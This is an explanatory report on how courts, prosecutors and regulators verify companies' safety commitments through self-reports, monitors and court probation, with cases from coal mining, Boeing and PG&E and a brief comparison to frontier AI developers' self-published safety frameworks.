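# Independent monitors and self-reporting as ways to verify companies' safety commitments

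## What does it take to verify a company's safety commitment?

A safety commitment is a company's promise about how it will limit harm. The promise may be voluntary, part of a contract or ordered by a court. Verifying it means establishing, with evidence beyond the company's word, whether the company kept it. To do this, courts, prosecutors and regulators use companies' reports on themselves, compliance officers inside companies, and independent monitors, who are outsiders serving under a sentence or settlement to check one company for a fixed period. Judges also supervise convicted companies on probation, as one did with the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) after a fatal gas-pipeline explosion. Verification is now also an issue for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, which publish their own safety promises and largely report on themselves.

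Under all of these arrangements, the company holds nearly all the evidence on whether it kept its promise, and it may gain by hiding a failure. It saves money every time it skips an inspection, and outsiders rarely notice because most skipped inspections cause no accident. Honest companies suffer too, because their reports look just like those of dishonest competitors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given that approach's record in other industries. They also doubt that publishing more would solve the problem, since many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

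### The five parts of verification

Verifying a safety commitment requires a claim precise enough to be proven false, access to evidence, a verifier free to reach an unwelcome finding, someone to receive that finding, and a consequence that follows from it. For example, a pipeline operator's promise to inspect each of its 10,000 welds every year is precise enough to be proven false.

A pipeline operator's promise to inspect every weld is fairly good because, unlike "We put safety first", it can be proven false by a single uninspected weld. But it doesn't define "inspect", which could mean glancing at the pipe while walking the line or examining it with X-ray equipment. It also doesn't specify which list of welds the operator will use. If the operator's register omits a stretch of pipe that it bought thirty years ago, the operator can inspect everything on the register and sincerely report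 full compliance. A checkable version of the promise would specify the method, the register, the deadline and the record that each inspection must leave.

Suppose that record is an X-ray film, which an expert can match to its weld. A verifier who sees only the annual summary learns that the operator claims 10,000 inspections, but one who can choose which films to examine learns much more. If the operator skipped 5% of the welds, a random draw of 60 will include at least one skipped weld about 95% of the time (the chance of missing them all is 0.95 to the power of 60, or roughly 4.6%). If the operator picks the 60, the chance of finding a skipped weld can be zero. Forged films would defeat the check, so the verifier may also want to X-ray a few welds again and talk to technicians, who may know if the crew filled in forms without inspecting the welds. US courts can order access of this kind.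 Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the chapter of the federal sentencing guidelines that covers companies, a judge may require a company on probation to submit to unannounced examinations of its books and let investigators question knowledgeable staff.

A verifier must also be able to report what the evidence shows. Doing so may hurt the career of an employee in the maintenance department, and a contractor may lose next year's contract. US prosecutors partly address this problem for monitors by restricting their later employment. Morford (2008), then acting deputy attorney general, told prosecutors in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* to obtain the company's promise not to employ its monitor for at least a year after the work ends. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors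 in Criminal Division Matters*, sets the minimum at two years for cases handled by the Justice Department's Criminal Division. A waiting period removes the prospect of an immediate job with the company, but the monitor may still want to look agreeable to the next company that needs one.

The finding must also reach someone who doesn't share the operator's reasons for hiding it. A report on the missing films is useless if it goes only to the manager who signed off the inspections. Morford advised monitors to report newly discovered misconduct directly to the government, and not to the company, when it endangers public health or safety, involves senior management or obstructs justice. The recipient must also be able to understand the finding, which a judge given only a box of X-ray films probably could not.

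Finally, someone must be able to penalize the operator for the weld inspections it skipped, or at least make it go back and do them. The penalty needed to deter skipping depends on how good the verifier's access is. If an inspection costs $500, skipping 500 welds saves the operator $250,000 a year. If the verifier catches the omission 95% of the time, a penalty of a little over $263,000 is enough to make skipping unprofitable. If the verifier catches it only 10% of the time, the penalty has to be more than $2.5 million. This calculation assumes that the operator cares only about money, which is too simple, but a lower chance of detection does call for a larger penalty. Heavier penalties can therefore partly make up for poor access, but not for a claim so vague that it can't be false.

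### The legal instruments

In the United States, the consequence usually comes through one of a few legal instruments. One is a guilty plea, in which the company admits the crime in court and the court convicts it. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's statistical summary *Sentenced Organizations*, 92% of the 110 organisations that federal courts sentenced in fiscal year 2025 had pleaded guilty.

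About 76% of the 110 received probation, a sentence under which the company must meet conditions that a judge enforces. Probation can last up to five years, and must last at least one for a felony. Judges have to impose it in some cases, such as when a company with 50 or more employees has no effective compliance programme. But two-thirds of the organisations sentenced in 2025 had fewer than 50 employees and only 7% were publicly traded, so the typical convicted company is very different from PG&E.

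Prosecutors can also settle a criminal case without a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge and the agreement with a court, then drop the charge if the company meets the terms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge, and the agreement stays with the parties. Morford explained the difference in 2008 because lawyers and courts were using the two names loosely. The difference matters for verification because a judge may never see a non-prosecution agreement. GAO (2009), the audit office of the US Congress, counted 3 agreements of both kinds combined in 2002, 41 in 2007 and 22 in 2008. The Sentencing Commission leaves these agreements out of its statistics, which therefore miss many cases in which a company promised prosecutors that it would reform.

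A consent decree settles a civil lawsuit brought by the government or another plaintiff. The two sides agree on terms, and a judge enters those terms as a court order. The company typically admits no wrongdoing, but if it breaks the decree, the judge can hold it in contempt of court.

### Four arrangements compared

A self-report is a statement that a company files or publishes about its own compliance or incidents. Company staff write it at company expense, and a regulator, a prosecutor or the public reads it. Boeing, for example, reported to prosecutors on its own compliance after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner. The law gives companies some reasons to be candid. Under the sentencing guidelines, a company that reports its own crime can receive a lower fine. Galeotti points out that in every corporate settlement with the Criminal Division, company leaders must personally certify, under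 penalty of law, that they have put an effective compliance programme in place. Such a certificate is an attestation, a formal statement by the company that a particular fact is true. It gives the signatory a reason to ask questions before signing, but it doesn't provide outsiders with new evidence.

An embedded compliance officer works inside the company and usually for it, although some regulators station their own staff on company premises. To count as effective under the sentencing guidelines, a compliance programme must give the person who runs it day to day adequate resources, suitable authority and direct access to the board. That access lets the officer bypass managers, but the board still decides what the company discloses. Of the 36 organisations whose fines federal judges set under the guidelines' main formula in 2025, one had an effective programme. That figure makes compliance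 programmes look weaker than they are, because companies with good ones presumably commit fewer crimes and more often persuade prosecutors to settle.

Settlement monitors come from outside the company. Global Investigations Review's *The Guide to Monitorships* (2019) describes an early version. When the brokerage Prudential Securities settled a fraud case in 1994, it had to accept an ombudsman on its board for three years, who sent the Justice Department quarterly reports on any criminal conduct. Under Galeotti's current procedure, the company proposes three to five candidates and names its first choice, and prosecutors then interview and vet the candidates. The company pays the monitor, but the Criminal Division caps the hourly rate and must approve the cost of each phase in advance. The monitor can report to both the company and the prosecutors. The company may reject a recommendation,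 but Morford wanted prosecutors to be told of the refusal and the reasons for it, and they may count it against the company. Monitors can't punish anyone, but prosecutors can extend the monitorship, or go ahead with the charge if the company breaks the agreement.

Under court-supervised probation, a judge oversees the company's compliance. The company sends periodic reports to the court or a probation officer, and pays for any experts the court hires to examine it. If the company violates a condition, the judge may lengthen the term, tighten the conditions, or revoke probation and resentence the company. For repeated violations, the judge may appoint a master or trustee to secure compliance. Probation can also include a monitor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Monitor Selection Process* (2023), which covers environmental crimes, requires prosecutors who want a monitor after a conviction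 to make the monitorship a condition of probation. The monitor then reports to both the court and the government, and must promptly tell them if the company withholds information or access to staff.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who reads the report | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The company | The company | Regulator, prosecutor or public | Whoever has legal power over the promise, if anyone |
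| Embedded compliance officer | The company, or a regulator | The officer's employer | Managers and board, or the regulator | The company can discipline staff; a regulator can use its legal powers |
| Settlement monitor | Prosecutors, usually from the company's list | The company | The company and prosecutors | Prosecutors, through the agreement or the charge |
| Court-supervised probation | A judge | The company pays for the court's experts | The judge or probation officer | The judge |

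Prosecutors who want to punish a company for breaching a deferred prosecution agreement must still obtain a conviction, whereas a company on probation under a judge's supervision has already been convicted.

### Monitors, auditors, inspectors and evaluators

People use these four titles loosely. In a memorandum on civil settlements, the U.S. Department of Justice uses "monitor" for any third party whose job is to check the other side's compliance, even if the settlement calls that person a trustee or auditor. The jobs still differ, and the pipeline helps to tell them apart.

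An inspector is normally an official with a legal right of entry, who digs down to a weld and compares it with the safety code. A technical evaluator measures how deep a crack is and at what pressure the weld will fail, but may know nothing about how the company runs its inspections. An auditor starts from a statement, such as the operator's claim to have inspected every weld in 2025, tests it against records and a set standard, and gives an opinion on it. A monitor stays for months or years and asks why supervisors signed blank forms and whether the new procedure will stop them from doing it again. Morford described the monitor's main task as checking that the company complies with the terms of an agreement meant to prevent a repeat of the misconduct. He said the monitor's job did not include investigating past wrongdoing, and that the monitor should be independent of both the company and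 the government.

One of these people can get a good result while another gets a bad one. For example, an evaluator may find sixty sound welds on a line where nobody has done an inspection for years.

### The same problem at AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues include companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art. A safety framework is a document in which such a developer promises to test for certain dangerous capabilities and to apply certain safeguards if it finds them. A system card is the developer's own published report on a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards.

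Outsiders who want to check that report have trouble getting access, the second part of verification. Brundage and colleagues find that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Some developers let outside assessors see more, but usually under individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and the developer can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer, are a recent attempt to improve on this. AI systems also change faster than pipelines do. A weld that passed inspection in March is probably still sound in June, but developers keep adjusting their models and the surrounding software, so an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

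A verifier also needs a way to gain access to the company. Probation follows a conviction, and settlement monitors usually follow an accusation, but a monitor can be appointed without either. Rosen (2019), in *What is a Post-Resolution Monitorship?*, gives the example of AT&T's merger with DirecTV, where a monitor checked compliance with the merger conditions although nobody had alleged wrongdoing. Although Rosen works for a firm that sells monitoring and has an interest in finding new uses for it, the example is fair. But AT&T had accepted the conditions to get its merger approved. A developer that voluntarily publishes a safety framework has made no such agreement, and unless a law or contract covers the promise, no official has the power to send in a verifier.

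## Can a company's reports on itself be trusted?

A company's report on itself is most believable when someone else could easily have discovered the same facts. Companies have confessed to violations that regulators hadn't found, and some of them behaved better afterwards. But industrial plants have reported cuts in pollution that don't match measurements of the air nearby, and the operator of a West Virginia coal mine kept hazards out of its official safety record before an explosion killed 29 people.

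### When does it pay to confess?

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a violator who cares only about money would confess. In their model, an authority examines people at random with probability *p*. An examination reveals any violation, and the violator then pays a penalty *s*. Anyone who confesses beforehand pays *r* instead and avoids the examination. A violator who stays silent pays *p* × *s* on average, so they would confess only if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*.

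Suppose a company has broken a safety rule and will pay $50 million if the regulator finds out. If the chance of detection is 10%, silence costs the company $5 million on average, so it will confess if the penalty for confessing is $5 million or less. At a 1% chance, the limit falls to $500,000. If there is no chance of detection, the company gains nothing by confessing, even if confessing carries no penalty.

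Even a 50% discount on a fine may not persuade a company to report its own violation. A company that would pay $25 million if it confessed and $50 million if it were caught will confess only if it thinks the regulator has at least a 50% chance of catching it. Kaplow and Shavell suspected that many real discounts were too small to persuade companies to confess.

In this model, even a large discount for confessing doesn't weaken deterrence, so long as the penalty for confessing equals the average fine a company would face if it stayed silent. A company facing a 10% chance of a $50 million fine will break the rule if it gains more than $5 million by doing so, and the same is true if it can confess for $5 million. If the regulator charges less than that, deterrence weakens. With a full amnesty, a company could break the rule, confess and keep the profit.

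Confessions reduce the number of inspections a regulator needs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 plants have broken a rule. Without self-reporting, a regulator that inspects 10% of the plants makes 100 visits and catches about 20 violators. If all 200 violators confess, the regulator can keep the same inspection rate for the other 800 plants with only 80 visits. It also learns about all 200 violations instead of 20, and can start fixing them. The fines total $1 billion whether 200 violators who confess pay $5 million each or 20 who are caught pay $50 million each.

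### Why confessions depend on inspections

If the regulator cut the other 80 visits too, companies would know that nobody checks and would have no reason to confess. Kaplow and Shavell prove that under the best self-reporting scheme, some checking is always worth its cost, however expensive each examination is. Suppose the regulator inspects hardly anyone and sets a very small fine for confessed violations. Nearly everyone who gains from the violation then commits it and confesses, which leaves few companies to inspect. Inspecting slightly more therefore costs very little, and it starts to deter violations.

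Regulators should also be more likely to examine a company that reports nothing than one that admits a serious violation. Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to violations of different severity and find that the chance of an examination should fall as the admitted violation gets worse. Suppose a company can pay at most $50 million, and can confess to the worst violation for $5 million or a lesser one for $2 million. To keep every company honest, the regulator must examine 10% of those that report nothing and 6.25% of those that admit the lesser violation (the $3 million they might be saving by hiding the worst one, divided by the $48 million they could still lose). It doesn't need to examine those that admit the worst violation, because they have nothing worse to hide.

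Inspectors also have to be able to find what the company is hiding. If the regulator visits 10% of companies but its inspectors miss half the violations, the real chance of detection is 5%, and the company in the earlier example will confess only if doing so costs $2.5 million or less. Kaplow and Shavell treat the inspectors' error rate as fixed. In practice a company can raise it, for instance by cleaning up just before a visit, and may find that cheaper than obeying the rule.

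The scheme may also be hard to sustain politically. If it works perfectly, every violator confesses and inspectors visit only innocent companies. After years of clean inspections, a legislature might reasonably wonder why it is paying for them. If it cut the budget, violators would stop confessing, and the regulator might take the lack of confessions as further evidence that companies were complying.

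Not every violator confesses, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons besides small discounts. Some violators underestimate the risk of getting caught or the size of the fine. Others don't know they have broken a rule. A firm may not realise, for example, that one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance. The most worrying violators are those who know they are unlikely to be caught. If the average company has a 10% chance of getting caught, the regulator may set the fine for companies that confess at $5 million. A company that has hidden its violation well enough to lower its own chance to 1% will not confess. The regulator will then hear mostly from companies it had a fair chance of catching anyway.

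The model also treats the violator as one person. In a company, shareholders pay the fine, but the manager who signed the false inspection form may lose their job. That manager could prefer to stay silent even when confessing would save the company millions. The regulator would then have to offer the manager some protection or find a way to hear directly from the company's technicians.

### Do companies that confess improve?

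The Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) resembles the model. It reduces fines for companies that promptly disclose and correct violations they discover themselves. Facilities were more likely to use the policy if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, as one would expect from the model.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators treated a disclosure as a sign that a company was policing itself well, and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. Toffel and Short conclude that the companies deserved this lighter treatment.

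The results differed by facilities' past records, at least in an earlier version of the study. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Short, 2008) measures performance by the number and probability of abnormal events that caused toxic pollution. These declined on average at facilities that policed themselves, but the improvement was statistically significant only at those with clean past records. There was no evidence of improvement at facilities with worse histories. Regulators seem to have noticed, because they reduced their scrutiny of the facilities that improved and kept watching the others.

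This is good evidence that voluntary disclosures can help a regulator decide where to send its inspectors, but weaker evidence that disclosing makes a company safer. Companies chose whether to disclose, and one that had just hired a competent environmental manager might have both reported more of its violations and polluted less. A regulator choosing between two plants with clean records doesn't need to know which explanation is right, but the distinction matters a lot for an operator with a long list of violations, because disclosures by such companies did little to predict their later behavior. Regulators also had compliance records to help them tell the two groups apart, which would have been much harder with the disclosures alone.

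Companies may also disclose mainly minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations disclosed under the Audit Policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and disclosures more often concerned failures to file required reports. Pfaff and Sanchirico question the EPA's claim that the policy's record proves its success.

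One explanation is that companies confess to paperwork errors and keep quiet about illegal emissions. Another is that companies careful enough to audit themselves don't have many serious violations to find. The comparison can't settle which is right. Either way, a pile of minor confessions may not save the regulator much. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, if an inspection costs $20,000 and the regulator would have inspected a violator 10% of the time, each confession saves it $2,000 on average. If handling a confession and collecting the payment costs more than about $2,200, the saving disappears. (The limit is slightly above $2,000 because the regulator would have had to collect a fine from 10% of the violators anyway.)

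### Reported pollution and measured pollution

Besides confessions, companies file routine figures, and outsiders can measure some of the same things themselves. US plants, for example, report their releases of toxic chemicals to the EPA, which publishes the figures in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory. The EPA also has instruments that measure chemicals in the air.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared plants' reports of their air emissions with readings from the EPA's monitors. The plants had reported large drops, but the monitors didn't always show similar drops in the concentration of the chemicals. Some mismatch is likely even if every plant is honest, because monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic and from businesses that don't have to report, and a change in the wind can alter a reading.

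Their second test avoids some of these problems because it uses only the first digit of each number. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. People who make up numbers tend not to reproduce it. De Marchi and Hamilton reasoned that where larger first digits were steadily rarer in the monitor readings, the plants' own figures should show a similar pattern. The figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, didn't, which they take as a sign that plants weren't reporting accurate estimates of these emissions.

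However, reports can be inaccurate for different reasons. A plant manager who invents a low number to avoid trouble would disrupt the pattern, but so might one who rounds every estimate or copies last year's figure. The test can't identify which plants' reports were wrong, or whether they reported too little or too much. It is more useful as an inexpensive way to decide which chemicals to investigate.

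Companies can also make themselves look worse than they are. A ProPublica reporter investigated EPA data that appeared to show dangerous, cancer-causing emissions in Portland, and learned that the apparent danger wasn't real. The figures had been on the EPA's website, yet they had led to no public outcry or enforcement. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own pollution, so the most likely explanation for such an error is carelessness. Having someone check the figures might fix that problem, which harsher penalties for lying would not.

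### The two sets of books at Upper Big Branch

Coal mining shows how much can go wrong when inspectors depend on a company's records. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners and injured two, according to *Upper Big Branch Mine–South* (2011), the final accident report by the US mine regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). The explosion was the country's largest coal mine disaster in 40 years. Performance Coal, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, operated the mine.

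US mine operators must examine their mines before and during each shift, and some areas weekly, and record every hazard in an examination book. Miners and government inspectors can read the book, and inspectors use it to decide where to look. MSHA found that the company at Upper Big Branch also kept production and maintenance books for internal use, and often recorded hazards there that it left out of the official book. Some of these hazards matched conditions in the mine at the time of the explosion. One was the practice of removing water sprays from the longwall shearer, a machine that cuts coal with large rotating drums. The sprays cool the rock and push methane, an explosive gas, away from the drums. Seven spray nozzles were missing on the day of the explosion, and MSHA concluded that the shearer probably ignited the gas. Coal dust that the company had let build up then carried the explosion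 through the mine.

Keeping a second book was not itself illegal. The offence was leaving hazards out of the official one, an MSHA official explained at a June 2011 briefing covered in Safety+Health's *MSHA*. He cited three dates on which the production book recorded safety problems that the official log didn't mention. Comparing production records with official ones is useful for any verifier. Managers need to know why a machine stopped or output fell, so they have a reason to keep production records accurate, even if they would rather an inspector never saw them.

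The company interfered with other sources of information too. An audit after the explosion found that the mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as the company reported. When inspectors arrived at the gate, surface staff warned the miners underground, giving them time to fix or hide hazards. The company also changed the airflow in areas inspectors planned to visit. In October 2011 a federal court convicted the mine's former head of security of lying to MSHA about the warnings to miners. Managers threatened miners who stopped production to deal with safety problems. MSHA's anonymous hotline received no complaints about underground conditions at the mine for about four years before the explosion, even though the mine was unsafe.

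In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the company had reduced the chance that an inspection would find a violation. More such inspections might not have helped much, because the miners could have acted on a warning before each one. To find violations, inspectors would have had to reach the coal face before the warning did, or compare the official book with records that the company had no reason to falsify.

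MSHA had been responsible for inspecting the mine, so it had some interest in emphasising the company's deceit over its own failure to detect it. But the production books were the company's own documents, and the conviction came from a court. The investigators also interviewed 269 people and reviewed about 88,000 pages of documents.

MSHA also reports that the company never corrected some hazards that it did record in the official book, such as conveyor belts that needed cleaning and areas that needed rock dust, a powder that stops coal dust from burning. The book also showed that the company had skipped some required examinations. Even an honest self-report can achieve nothing if nobody who reads it makes the company act.

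### Boeing's agreement without a monitor

In a criminal case against Boeing, prosecutors said that two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about when flight-control software known as MCAS could activate on the 737 MAX. As a result, the FAA, which already relied on Boeing employees for some of its certification work, left the software out of a report that determined what pilots would learn about the aircraft. Two 737 MAX airliners later crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor gave a false reading.

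In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and signed a deferred prosecution agreement with it. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal penalty and $500 million for the victims' families. Most of the rest went to airlines. For three years, Boeing had to strengthen its compliance programme, meet prosecutors regularly and send them written reports on its progress.

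The agreement didn't require an independent monitor. The department's reasons were that the misconduct was not widespread, few employees took part, senior managers had not facilitated it, and Boeing had already improved its compliance programme and would report on further improvements. Some of the families challenged the agreement, which prosecutors had negotiated without consulting them. Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Texas who had the case, ruled in 2022 that the people killed in the crashes were crime victims under federal law, but in 2023 he ruled that he had no power to rewrite the agreement.

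On January 5, 2024, two days before the three years were up, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and nobody had made the required record of its removal.

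A monitor would not necessarily have prevented this. The agreement was about fraud, so a monitor appointed under it would probably have spent more time on how Boeing employees dealt with regulators than on bolts in a factory. We can only guess whether a monitor would have noticed poor record-keeping.

In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing replied that it had honoured the terms. The blowout may not have prompted the department's decision, since prosecutors had until July to decide on Boeing's compliance anyway. But after three years of reports from the company to prosecutors, the two sides still disagreed on whether the programme worked, a question an independent monitor could have examined during that time.

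Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty. The deal included another $243.6 million fine, at least $455 million of spending on compliance and safety, three years of probation and, this time, an independent monitor. The Justice Department called the deal a strong result that would bring a conviction and outside oversight. Many of the victims' families called it far too lenient. They wanted a public trial, a much larger fine and a monitor controlled by the judge.

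O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly because of its terms for the monitor. He objected to a provision that the department consider diversity when choosing the monitor. He also thought the court had too small a role, since the department would make the choice and Boeing's probation would not require it to follow the monitor's recommendations. In his view, the government had tried and failed to make Boeing comply, and the public interest now required the court to be involved.

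Boeing and the Justice Department then reached a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025, which spared the company a conviction. Boeing committed to paying or investing more than $1.1 billion, including an additional $444.5 million for the victims' families, and to hiring a compliance consultant instead of an independent monitor. The department argued that the agreement secured money and reforms immediately, avoided the risk of losing at trial, and was supported or not opposed by the relatives of many victims. Boeing said it would meet its obligations and keep improving its safety and compliance programmes. Other families objected that the company would escape both a trial and truly independent oversight.

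In November 2025 O'Connor granted the department's request to dismiss the charge. He wrote that the agreement did not provide the accountability needed to keep air passengers safe, but that the law did not let him refuse just because he disagreed with the prosecutors. Some of the families then asked the federal appeals court in New Orleans to revive the case.

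## What does court-supervised probation achieve?

When O'Connor rejected Boeing's plea deal, he complained that it gave the court too small a role. Two other federal judges have played much larger roles. William Alsup in San Francisco supervised PG&E for most of its five-year probation, and Patricia Seitz in Miami supervised Princess Cruise Lines and its parent company, Carnival, for five years. Both judges learned things that the companies had hidden or ignored. Seitz also made Carnival reorganise how it handles compliance, though she wasn't sure the changes would last. Alsup got PG&E to take some useful fire precautions, but the company started wildfires that killed 113 people during its probation, and he concluded that he had failed to rehabilitate it.

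### From conviction to sanction

PG&E's probation followed a conviction at trial, and Princess's followed a guilty plea. Federal courts used to impose probation by suspending another sentence. Justia's *Authority and Background* explains that probation is now a sentence in its own right. A judge can combine it with a fine, and Princess also had to pay $40 million.

The judge sets the conditions of probation at sentencing. The sentencing guidelines list mandatory and recommended conditions, but in the Princess case the most detailed ones came from the plea agreement. Seitz (2022), who later described the case to the Sentencing Commission without naming the company, says the agreement included a 57-page environmental compliance plan. The plan covered several of Carnival's cruise brands and dealt with sewage and air emissions as well as the oily waste that had led to the conviction.

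A probation officer, who works for the court, then tracks whether the company meets the conditions. Probation offices aren't equipped to inspect dozens of ships or thousands of miles of power line, so the judge may also appoint a monitor at the company's expense. Seitz had both a monitor and an outside auditor, and she insisted on having them in place before sentencing so they could help her set expectations from the start. The auditor's staff examined ships in detail, while the monitor looked for the reasons behind repeated violations.

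If the company appears to break a condition, the probation officer can ask the judge to revoke probation. The company then admits the violation or contests it at a hearing. A judge who finds a violation can tighten the conditions or resentence the company. Judges can also propose new conditions without revoking probation. Alsup did this by ordering PG&E to "show cause", or explain why he shouldn't adopt the conditions he proposed.

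Revocation frightens a person on probation because it can mean prison, but a company can't go to prison, so the judge is left mostly with fines and stricter conditions. Seitz calls this a "limited toolbox". Before the pandemic Carnival made $3 billion to $4 billion a year in profit, so the $20 million it paid for its first probation violations was about two days' worth. Her one much bigger threat was to keep Carnival's ships out of US ports. Alsup had nothing similar, because he couldn't realistically shut down a utility that much of Northern California relies on for electricity.

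Probation is also short, and a company that dislikes supervision knows when it will end. Both companies received the five-year maximum at the start, which left the judges little room to threaten a longer term.

### PG&E's power lines

PG&E's probation resulted from the 2010 explosion of one of its gas pipelines in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes (Dalton, 2022, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*). A federal jury convicted the company of six felonies in 2016, and its probation began in January 2017. The first judge, Thelton Henderson, appointed Mark Filip, a former federal judge and deputy attorney general, as monitor, KQED reported. Judge Alsup took over the case when Henderson retired.

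PG&E's crimes concerned gas pipelines, but its power lines soon became the more urgent danger. Alsup wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022) that PG&E had for decades neglected its legal duty to clear trees and branches from around its lines, leaving a huge backlog by 2017. That year strong winds blew trees and branches onto the lines, and PG&E caused seventeen of the Wine Country fires. The Camp Fire followed in 2018. In June 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E didn't prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says* (2020).

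In an order of January 9, 2019, Alsup (2019) proposed new probation conditions for PG&E. The company would have to reinspect its grid, deal with dangerous trees and repair weak equipment. KQED reported that during the fire season PG&E would be allowed to send electricity only through lines it had found safe in the prevailing wind. Filip would spot-check the inspections in the field and report to the court every month.

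PG&E strongly opposed having to cut the power, partly arguing that its customers depended on it. It was more willing to accept scrutiny, and in its *Response to Order to Show Cause* (2019) it did not object to extra reporting or a larger role for the monitor. The company also argued that it had told the probation office about an investigation into the earlier Honey Fire. Alsup nonetheless found in January that PG&E had violated its probation, according to KQED.

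In March Judge Alsup revised the proposal. PG&E would have to obey all the laws on clearing vegetation and meet the targets in its own wildfire plan, Reorg reported. PG&E already had to obey those laws, but making compliance a condition of probation allows the judge to treat a breach as a probation violation and respond to it himself. The proposal would also have barred PG&E from paying dividends until it complied with the clearance rules. PG&E's *Response to Second Order to Show Cause* (2019) reserved the company's objection to that condition. On April 3 Alsup issued an order under which Filip's team began inspecting the tree work.

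Filip (2019) reported the team's first observations in July. Contractors were missing many trees they should have dealt with, and PG&E's systems for recording and assigning the work were unreliable. NBC Bay Area's *PG&E Safety Monitor Alerts Judge of Tree-Trimming Issues Near Power Lines* reported that the team had reviewed more than 1,500 projects and found about 400 potentially dangerous trees that nobody had trimmed. Claims Journal (2019) reported that three of the problems were active wildfire threats in high-risk areas.

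Filip also noted that five of PG&E's six convictions involved bad record-keeping in its gas business. PG&E replied that it shared his concerns and had more work to do, and that more than 120 million trees could grow or fall into its lines (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). In September, its lawyer told Alsup that one contractor had filed a report so false that PG&E barred the contractor from further work (Claims Journal, 2019). A PG&E manager who relied on such records could have unknowingly sent the court a false report.

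The monitor found a problem with the company's targets as well. PG&E aimed to do extra clearance along 2,455 miles of line in 2019. It had rated 100 circuits, or stretches of line, as much riskier than 596 others, but it did about 59% of the extra work on the lower-risk ones. Filip gave these figures in an October 2020 letter, reported by Courthouse News, and wrote that PG&E had pushed to reach its mileage target without giving priority to reducing fire risk. A court can easily check a mileage target, but a company can meet it by clearing miles where a fire is unlikely.

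PG&E's tree work improved and then got worse. By late 2019 the company had reduced the number of problem trees it missed to about one per mile, but later audits found nearly five per mile, according to NBC Bay Area. PG&E's internal audits also suggest a decline. Its slides on the 2020 tree work show 64% more findings than in 2019, although its auditors had examined 17% fewer trees, so the number of findings per tree roughly doubled.

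Alsup blamed much of this on outsourcing. PG&E had repeatedly told him it was behind on the work because it couldn't find enough contractors. In January 2020 he proposed that the company hire and train its own crews (Alsup, 2020), and a condition of probation eventually required it to employ at least thirty inspectors. He later regretted not requiring more.

### PG&E's power shutoffs

Alsup didn't order the power shutoffs he had proposed, but he kept urging them, and PG&E eventually adopted a programme voluntarily. Despite severe windstorms in 2019, the programme's first year, PG&E's distribution lines, which carry power to local customers, caused no wildfires. One of its long-distance transmission lines started the Kincade Fire. The company's photographs showed that hundreds of trees and branches had fallen on lines it had switched off, and many would have started fires if the power had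 been on.

After customers complained about losing power, PG&E loosened its criteria so that more lines stayed on during storms, and the court found out only later. In 2020 a tree fell on a live line in a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people and destroyed 204 structures. Because Alsup had left the shutoff programme voluntary, PG&E could weaken it without asking him. But an order would have made a criminal court responsible for deciding when people lost their electricity, so his reluctance to issue one is understandable.

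The Dixie Fire, in July 2021, was a clearer failure of judgment. At dawn PG&E learned that a dam and a highway tunnel had lost power. Both were on a ten-mile line with only one other customer, a railroad whose signals had battery backup, so switching off the line would have inconvenienced nobody. PG&E left it on. Its staff took more than five hours to reach the dam and another four to reach the fault. A tree had fallen on the line and blown two of its three fuses, but the third wire was still live. Current ran from it through the tree into the ground, heating the tree until it caught fire. The fire became the second largest in California's history.

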